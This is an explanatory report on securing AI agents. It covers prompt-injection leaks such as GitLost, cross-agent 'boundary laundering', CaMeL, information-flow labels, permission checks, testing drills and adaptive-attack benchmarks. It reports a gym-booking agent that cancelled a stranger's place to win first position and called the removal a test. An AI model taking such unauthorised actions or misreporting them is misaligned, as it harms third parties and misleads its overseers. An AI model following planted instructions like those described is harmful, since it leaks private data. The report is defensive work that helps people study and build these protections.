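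Florian Roth, a security researcher, considers the story misleading because Andrew asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. Roth's objection is weaker if the agent acted before Andrew asked. The Next Web says the first cancellation came before Andrew asked for anything, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) presents it as a response to his request. The extract from the ABC's report in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) is consistent with either order.

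The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about the incident on 11 August, treating it as an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. ASD advises people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other users may be involved.

Andrew couldn't repair the gym's software, but he could have put a small program between it and his agent. If that program had allowed only bookings, waiting lists and cancellations in his own name, the stranger would have kept their place. Graham Barlow of TechRadar takes the simpler precaution of telling the agent in his prompts to use only the options open to an ordinary user, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This may help, but Uppala's experiment showed that models sometimes ignore such instructions.

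### Private code in public comments

In July 2026 the company Noma Security showed how an agent's separate permissions could combine to leak data. GitHub stores software projects in public and private "repositories". Its Agentic Workflows feature lets an agent do routine jobs in them, such as responding to issues, which are reports and requests people post about a project. A single issue in a public repository was enough to extract data from private ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

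The agent could read issues from strangers, read private repositories and post public comments. Each ability has an ordinary use, but together they let a stranger's text reach the agent and private material leak through a public comment.

Noma's researchers ran the attack themselves, so it shows that the leak was possible, not that anyone lost data. SiliconANGLE calls the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, which would make it GitHub's job to change the product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, in which case the operator would need to change the settings. The operator can remove the agent's access to private repositories under either view.

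### The same leak across two agents

The shop could create a similar leak without giving any one agent all three abilities. Suppose it lets the ticket agent read customers' postal addresses, to help with complaints about missing parcels, and lets the planning agent email customers about their complaints.

Someone then opens a ticket containing a planted instruction. The ticket agent looks up the home address on account 7731, which belongs to another customer, and includes it in the summary. The planning agent reads the summary and emails it to an address supplied in the ticket, so a stranger learns where that customer lives. Both agents used their own certificates, and the shop had permitted every call.

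### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such designs. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter a record or a booking, for example) or communicate externally.

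If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or let it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent uses the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because a planted instruction from the internet could still be in its context.

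For the shop, the result depends on whether the reviewer counts what arrives through other agents:

| | Untrustworthy input | Private data | Change or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Yes | Yes | Only by writing summaries |
| Planning agent, counting only its own tools | No | No | Yes |
| Planning agent, counting what summaries contain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The design fails for the reason shown in the last row, though a reviewer who looked only at each agent's tools could approve it. Splitting the three properties among agents helps only if it also limits what the agents pass to each other.

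The shop could keep this design if a person approved every email, but with 2,000 tickets a day it would be cheaper to remove the ticket agent's access to addresses. For a missing parcel, the agent could write "check the address on the account", and the courier's booking software could look up the address without showing it to a model.

The Rule of Two wouldn't have helped the person on the gym's waiting list. Nobody has reported a planted instruction in that case, and an agent that can access a sensitive system and change it has only two of the properties, which the rule allows. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

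### Labels that follow the data

The ticket agent needs addresses for some replies to customers, so instead of removing its access to them, the shop could label each piece of data and check the labels before sending anything out. This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually show whether data is trusted and whether it is public or secret. A more detailed secrecy label lists who may read the data.

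When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the rule for readers is

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose the customer with account 1042 opened the malicious ticket. That customer and the staff may read the ticket, while the customer with account 7731 and the staff may read the stolen address. Only the staff may read both, so only they may read a summary made from both.

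To close the leak, the mail service should send a message only to someone who is allowed to read everything that went into it. The service should also accept an account number instead of an email address and look up the email address in the customer's record, because the ticket could contain a false email address. The customer with account 1042 can still get an email containing their own postal address, because they are allowed to read both the ticket and the address.

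Labels are harder to apply when a language model writes the message, because the model draws on its whole input and software can't reliably tell which words came from which source. The safe choice is to label the output with every restriction that applies to any part of the input. But if the ticket agent handles fifty customers' tickets in one session, soon only staff may read anything it writes. The shop should therefore start a new session for each ticket.

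### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids some of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL with Progent and other systems that enforce policy outside the model.

Suppose Helen asks an assistant to read ticket 8841 and email the customer that the parcel will arrive on Friday. With CaMeL it would work like this:

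1. A "privileged" model reads Helen's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
ticket = read_ticket(8841)
address = ask_reader("Find the customer's email", ticket)
send_email(to=address, text="Your parcel will arrive on Friday")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
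3. A "quarantined" model reads the ticket and returns an email address. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. The address came from the ticket, so it is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a call and its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
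6. If the policy trusts the address, the email goes out. Otherwise the system can ask Helen to approve it.

CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were tickets that gave their holder access to something.

A planted line in the ticket can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the ticket, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. DeepMind researchers found this weakness in an earlier design by Simon Willison, which had both models but no tags. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees. He admits he likes it partly because it builds on his own work.

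### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's policies can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of the 48 runs that contained no attack (37.5 per cent). Two different models gave the same result. The completion rate was about twice as high with the checks off.

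The checks refused so much because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill using the details in a file. Garby and colleagues built a rival system in which the program can explicitly mark such a value as acceptable. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The system can't detect the bad payment from its labels, because the user had asked the agent to obey the file. Helen should therefore never tell an agent to do whatever a ticket asks.

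This comparison comes from the makers of a competing system and covers 16 banking tasks, so 37.5 per cent isn't a general completion rate for CaMeL. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo for FIDES, another system that tracks data. The loss depends heavily on the policies and on how often a task has to act on information from strangers.

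It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the tags. In about two-thirds of the banking attacks, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so the fixed program was generally enough to stop them. With the checks off, CaMeL on one model still resisted 138 of 141 runs of the remaining attacks. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these prepared attacks did, but an operator should consider whether stopping the last few attacks is worth losing half the completed tasks. It might be worth it for bank transfers, where one successful attack could be very expensive.

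CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that CaMeL may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model several times for one task. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and CaMeL's approval requests can cause prompt fatigue.

CaMeL's guarantees also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that its tracking can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step, and that retries could reveal a secret a little at a time. *SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several permitted flows can still combine into a harmful one. *CaMeLoT* adds that the policies are "temporally local", so they don't readily express rules about a sequence of calls. For example, if a faulty program emailed each of the shop's 40,000 customers their own address, every email could comply with the policies, so the shop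 would still need a daily limit on emails.

### When agents give each other instructions

Running CaMeL in every agent doesn't necessarily protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, then asked the group to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants.

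The database agent and the coordinator kept to their original programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted because the coordinator was its user. The messaging agent then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

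The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but cannot see the data, which keeps its tags. The interpreter refuses any instruction that includes text from a tool.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting:

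| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Most of the improvement came from using CaMeL at all, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on that model. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results show whether planted text could change the agents' plans, not whether it could change an email address within a plan.

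On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may shrink as models improve, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

The planning agent needs the summaries to decide what to do about each complaint, so the shop can't just hide them. But a quarantined model could read each summary and choose from a fixed list, such as "trace the parcel", "propose a refund" or "pass to staff". A planted instruction couldn't add an option, but it could still influence the choice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". If a fraudster got the model to choose "propose a refund", the refund service would still run its checks.

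### Permission tied to a purpose

The same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. The ticket agent needs a customer's address to trace a parcel, but not to deal with a broken kettle. Some security companies therefore want permissions to depend on what the agent is trying to do.

Apelblat argues for this in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*. He is chief executive of Token Security and has a commercial interest in the subject. In his scheme, a permission becomes active only when an agent's declared intent and its circumstances match limits that somebody approved beforehand. He argues that if nobody considers agents' purposes, one that only observes a cloud service could end up with the same broad access as one that changes it. But ordinary permissions can already separate reading from changing, as the shop's matrix does. He is more persuasive when he argues that reviewers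 can't meaningfully check thousands of small permissions but can judge whether an agent should be doing a certain kind of work.

An agent's own statement of its purpose is not proof of that purpose, which weakens any check that relies on it. If the ticket agent had to declare a purpose before reading an address, it could write "missing parcel" even if it had been hijacked. The gym agent described removing a stranger as a test. According to The Next Web, Alex Salazar, whose company Arcade sells authorisation software for agents, argues that whatever takes an action must never authorise itself.

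A user or operator can avoid this problem by fixing the purpose before the agent starts. A customer of the shop could sign in and choose "My parcel hasn't arrived" from a form. Ordinary code would record that purpose before any model read the ticket, and give the agent access to that account's address until the ticket closed. A dishonest customer could choose the wrong purpose, but would only give the agent access to their own address. Apelblat's approved profiles could work the same way, as long as the agent can't choose between them.

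This is harder for a general assistant because its user may give it a new task after it has read text from strangers, as in the browser example from Christodorescu and colleagues.

Even a genuine purpose can justify a harmful method. Andrew really did want a better place on the waiting list, and removing a stranger served that purpose. A system that checked only whether an action helped achieve the goal would have approved it. The purpose therefore has to come with limits on what the agent may read and change. The shop's limits might be:

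| Purpose | Who sets it | What the agents may read | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel | The customer, after signing in | That ticket, order and address | Email that customer and ask the courier to trace the parcel |
| Faulty item | The customer, after signing in | That ticket and order | Email that customer and propose a refund |
| Anything else | Ordinary code, by default | That ticket | Pass it to staff |

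The last row applies refusal by default to purposes. If one ticket in twenty fell into that row, staff would have to handle 100 tickets a day themselves. They could reduce that number by adding a purpose for any kind of request that kept coming up.

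## Testing whether the restrictions hold

The shop's design now restricts its agents, but the running system may not match the design. Anthropic's test network, for example, was supposed to be closed but turned out to be open to the internet. Before deciding whether the agents may go live, a reviewer should therefore test what the system does, and treat diagrams and settings pages as claims to be checked.

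### Seven checks, in order

An agent missing from the registry would also be missing from every later check, so the reviewer should start there.

| Check | Evidence that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the registry with the agents running | Every running copy matches an entry with a current owner, and somebody can explain every entry that has no running copy |
| 2. Compare permissions granted with permissions used | Staff have removed each unused permission or written down why the agent needs it |
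| 3. Send requests that the system must refuse | The records of the system that would have acted show that nothing happened |
| 4. Switch off the decision service | A request that worked a minute earlier now fails |
| 5. Revoke a credential | The last successful call falls within a time limit that the shop set beforehand |
| 6. Try to change the rules and logs from an agent's account | Every attempt fails, and security staff get an alert |
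| 7. Trace one action back to a person | Someone who didn't build the system finds out who authorised the action, and for what task, from the records alone |

For the first check, the list of running agents has to come from a source other than the registry, because a list taken from the registry will always match it. The reviewer can look at the programs on each machine, the certificates the identity service has issued and the model supplier's usage records. The usage records may reveal an agent that somebody started as an experiment, because it still needs a model. The shop expects 16 copies. If the other sources show 17, somebody has to explain the extra one before the review continues.

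To check whether an agent has more access than it needs, the reviewer should read its permissions from the live rules and compare them with perhaps 90 days of logs. If a refund agent with a £200 limit never paid more than £130 in that time, the limit may be too high. Logs alone can't show which permissions an agent needs, because a hijacked agent may have used some it didn't need, and an agent may need a permission for the year-end accounts that it didn't use all spring. The comparison covers one agent at a time, so the reviewer should also trace how a ticket could lead to a payment through several agents.

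### Requests the system must refuse

The reviewer first sends a request that should succeed, such as a £60 refund on a test order, and confirms that it does. The reviewer then repeats the request with one detail changed each time, such as an amount of £60.01, a different account, an expired token or the planning agent's certificate. If a request had two faults, a refusal wouldn't show which check had worked. Most of these changes come from the shop's decision table. The reviewer should also send a valid request straight to the refund service, which must reject it because it didn't come through the enforcement point.

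A script that holds the agent's credentials should send the test requests. If the reviewer instead asks the agent to pay £450 and the model declines, the request never reaches the enforcement point, so that point is not tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

Before passing the test, the reviewer should confirm that the payment doesn't appear in the payment company's records, because a "deny" in the log doesn't prove that it was blocked. According to AWS, AgentCore's policy engine has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that records decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, the log would show a refusal even though the customer received the money.

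### Outage and revocation drills

To test an outage, the reviewer switches off the decision service and sends a request that the shop would normally allow, because the system might refuse an invalid request for some other reason. The reviewer should repeat a request that succeeded a minute earlier, with a new request number, since a stored approval could let it through.

A service can also fail without stopping. The reviewer should separately test a ten-second delay, an error and a garbled reply, because different code may handle each one. When the service recovers, the enforcement point should check every queued refund again, and the broker should pay each refund only once. The shop can run these tests on a test copy, but it should also run them on the live system at a quiet hour, since the settings may differ.

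For the revocation drill, a script uses the agent's credential to make one harmless request a second, such as reading the agent's task list. Staff revoke the credential and note the time. If they revoke it at 14:00:00 and the last successful request is at 14:03:20, the delay is 200 seconds. The script should keep running for another hour in case the agent's helper program obtains a new certificate.

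The shop's enforcement point looks up the agent in the registry at each request, so access there should end within seconds. A service that checks only the certificate will accept it until it expires. The shop's certificates last ten minutes and the helper renews them halfway through, so at a random moment a certificate has between five and ten minutes left. The reviewer should revoke the credential just after a renewal to measure the worst case, and repeat the drill at every service the agent can reach. Closing Helen's account needs a separate drill, because tokens made from hers may still work after the account is closed.

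The joint guidance recommends testing how an organisation would contain a compromised agent, but it sets no time limit for revoking the agent's access. The shop has to choose a limit based on what the agent could do before then. At one ticket a second, a hijacked ticket agent could read 600 tickets in ten minutes.

### Attacking the rules and tracing a refund

For the sixth check, the script tries to raise the refund limit by a penny, add an agent to the registry, switch the policy engine to log-only mode and delete a log entry. The reviewer should create the rule and the log entry for the test, so that a successful attempt does no damage. Afterwards, the reviewer recalculates the log's hash chain and compares it with the copy on the separate system. Failing this check undermines all the other results.

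The last check traces a refund chosen at random from the payment company's records, because the shop's own log may be missing some refunds. The tester should be able to follow the refund from the payment to the broker's request number, the enforcement point's decision, the token, and finally Helen and the ticket. A refund that began with the planning agent is the best test, because a chain of agents is harder to trace.

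In one hypothetical case in the joint guidance, several agents approve payments together and an error occurs. Nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused it, partly because the logs are fragmented. Putting the same request number in every log would prevent much of this confusion. The logs fail the check if a developer has to fill in a missing step from memory, even if the developer is right.

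### Two error rates

The third check produces a list of passes and failures, which the reviewer can turn into two rates:

- The wrong-permit rate is the number of wrong permits divided by the number of requests the system should have refused.
- The wrong-refusal rate is the number of wrong refusals divided by the number of requests the system should have allowed.

Neither the wrong-permit rate nor the wrong-refusal rate is enough on its own, because a system can bring the first to zero by refusing every request and the second to zero by allowing every request. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 10 of 1,000 requests are unauthorised and the system allows all 1,000, its accuracy is 99 per cent but its wrong-permit rate is 100 per cent.

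Somebody, preferably a person who didn't write the rules, has to decide the correct answer to each test request before the test. Otherwise the reviewer may accept whatever the system does. A wrong-refusal rate of 2 per cent would stop about two of the shop's 100 daily refunds.

The wrong-refusal rate still doesn't show whether agents finish their work. Uppala gave each of his three models 140 legitimate requests, and his filter blocked none of the authorised calls they attempted. Yet with the filter, the share of tasks that Qwen 2.5 7B completed correctly fell from 59.3 to 48.6 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B's share rose from 73.6 to 82.1 per cent. Uppala attributes these differences to the change in the list of tools the models saw. A reviewer should therefore report completed tasks alongside the two error rates.

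### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the reviewer sends 300 requests that the system should refuse, and it refuses them all. The true wrong-permit rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrong permit in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

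For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how many unauthorised requests the agents make. If the shop's agents make five a day, the bound is equivalent to one wrong permit every 20 days. If a large bank's agents make 10,000 a day, the test result is consistent with up to 100 wrong permits daily. Lowering that bound to one a day would take about 30,000 clean trials. A single wrong permit in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, but the reviewer should first find out what caused it. Once somebody fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

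The trials also have to be independent and resemble the requests the system will receive. Sending the same £450 request 300 times to ordinary code amounts to one trial, because the code gives the same answer each time. For code, testing the edges of each rule is more useful, such as requests for £200 and £200.01 when the limit is £200. Repeating a request makes more sense when a language model helps make the decision, because its answers can vary.

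The bound doesn't apply to an opponent who adapts, because he doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets a model to approve a false claim. A test with 300 random wordings has a 74 per cent chance of missing every wording that works. A fraudster who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and he will probably need fewer tries if he learns from each failure. Once he finds one, he can use it in every ticket, and his success rate may be close to 100 per cent even though the average over all wordings is still 0.1 per cent.

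Random trials are good for estimating how often ordinary mistakes get past the restrictions. To test against deliberate attacks, the reviewer needs either a method that covers every request or a tester who adapts as an attacker would.

### What analysis of the rules can prove

Software can check every request that a set of Cedar rules might receive. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free tool that turns the rules into a mathematical formula and passes it to a solver. To find out whether the ticket agent can ever pay a refund, the shop has the solver search for a refund request from that agent that the rules would allow. The solver either returns such a request as a counterexample or proves that the rules never give the agent that access.

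The same tool can reveal wrong refusals. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three to make it easier to read. The new version bans viewing private files, which also locks owners out of their own private photos. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive. A developer who tested only strangers' access would have missed the error.

In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved that five such analyses miss no violations and raise no false alarms, provided the solver is correct. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, and most queries took milliseconds. The flagged rules overlapped or had no effect, so they may not have given anyone unauthorized access, but they suggest that even experts write rules that don't do quite what they expect.

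The proofs cover only requests that fit the schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and data that the rules may mention. Suppose the shop's schema requires every refund request to include the order's age. The solver could then prove that nobody can refund an order more than 90 days old. But that proof doesn't cover a request that arrives without the age, which can still get past the ban, as described earlier. The enforcement point should reject anything that doesn't fit the schema.

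A proof also can't show that the rules match what people wanted. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. If the schema records only that someone is a "band member", a member of any band can download it. No later check of the rules can detect this, because the schema can't express which band a person belongs to. The shop would make the same mistake if it recorded Helen as a support worker but left out her 12 accounts.

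Such errors seem common when a language model writes the rules. In 200 cases where Vatsa and colleagues had reference rules, a model working directly from the written requirements produced equivalent rules in 132, or 66 per cent. Their system splits the requirements into small statements, which a person or another model approves, then uses a solver to check the finished rules against them. Its rules matched the reference in 178 cases, or 89 per cent, leaving 22 that didn't match despite the review and the solver.

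The shop could use part of this method without the software. For each agent, its staff would describe a "floor" of requests that the rules must allow and a "ceiling" that the rules must not exceed. If F is the floor, P is the set of requests the rules permit and C is the ceiling, the solver checks that

F ⊆ P ⊆ C

A failure on the left means the rules refuse access they should permit, and a failure on the right means they permit access they should refuse. Staff should write F and C from what the business needs, because if they copied them from the existing rules, the check would pass even if those rules were wrong.

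Analysis of the rules also cannot show that every route passes through the enforcement point. If the refund agent's machine still holds an old key for the payment company, the agent can bypass the enforcement point and send money, even though the proof about the rules still holds. The reviewer has to look for such routes by trying to connect from each agent's machine to every core system, shared service and outside account.

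The reviewer should also confirm that someone ran the analysis by asking to see the results for the rules now in force. AgentCore can reject a new rule if the analysis finds a problem, but according to AWS's documentation, with the `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` setting it checks only whether the rule fits the schema.

### What security benchmarks measure

A supplier may offer a benchmark score as evidence that its agent is safe. Most benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 give an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace, plant instructions in the material it reads and count how often it follows those instructions. The resulting attack rate is similar to a wrong-permit rate, but it covers only the attacks in the benchmark. In AgentDojo and many other benchmarks, those attacks are fixed, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording.

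Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much difference it makes when an attacker adapts to the defence. They added an attacking model that receives the results of its planted instructions, infers what kind of defence is in place and writes a new version. It had only six rounds for each target. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones succeeded.

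A low attack success rate can also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so almost any product tested on that model would look excellent. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user had specified the action and every detail, and 54.2 per cent when the user had left the choice of action to a document. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would therefore understate the risk to an assistant that works through someone's to-do list. Even when there was no attack, PIGuard reduced the number of tasks completed by between a quarter and a half, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

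Other researchers have found even larger gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 per cent, but an adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a group of defences that included MetaSecAlign, and the highest adaptive rate it reports for the group is 50.0 per cent. These results suggest that an adaptive score also depends heavily on the attacker's method and effort, so a reviewer should ask about both.

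*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, shows most clearly how the attacker's effort affects the result. Attacks taken from a public competition in which people write planted instructions had succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1 per cent of the time. In the report's tests, 16 cooperating agents attacked each model in 100 invented scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker Gemini attackers in all or nearly all scenarios when they had 150 tries. When the attackers also used Argon, they broke through its defences in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320. A defence that looks sound today may therefore weaken when attackers get a better model.

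These figures don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. An attack on a scenario counted as successful if any attempt worked, and the researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, and a model might follow harmful instructions less often. The test also ended when the model wrote the tool call, which an enforcement point could still have refused.

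Adaptive testing can also provide evidence that a defence works. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code that checked the model's replies let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Blocking a secret is probably easier than recognising a false refund claim, so the shop couldn't expect the same result from a filter on its tickets.

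The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The shop's reviewer can rely less on benchmarks by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. The script from the third check tests this case, because it can send any request with the agent's own credentials. If the script can't get more than £10,000 out of the shop in a day, neither can a hijacked refund agent with the same access. A better benchmark score would mean that the loss was less likely, but it wouldn't change the most the shop could lose in a day.
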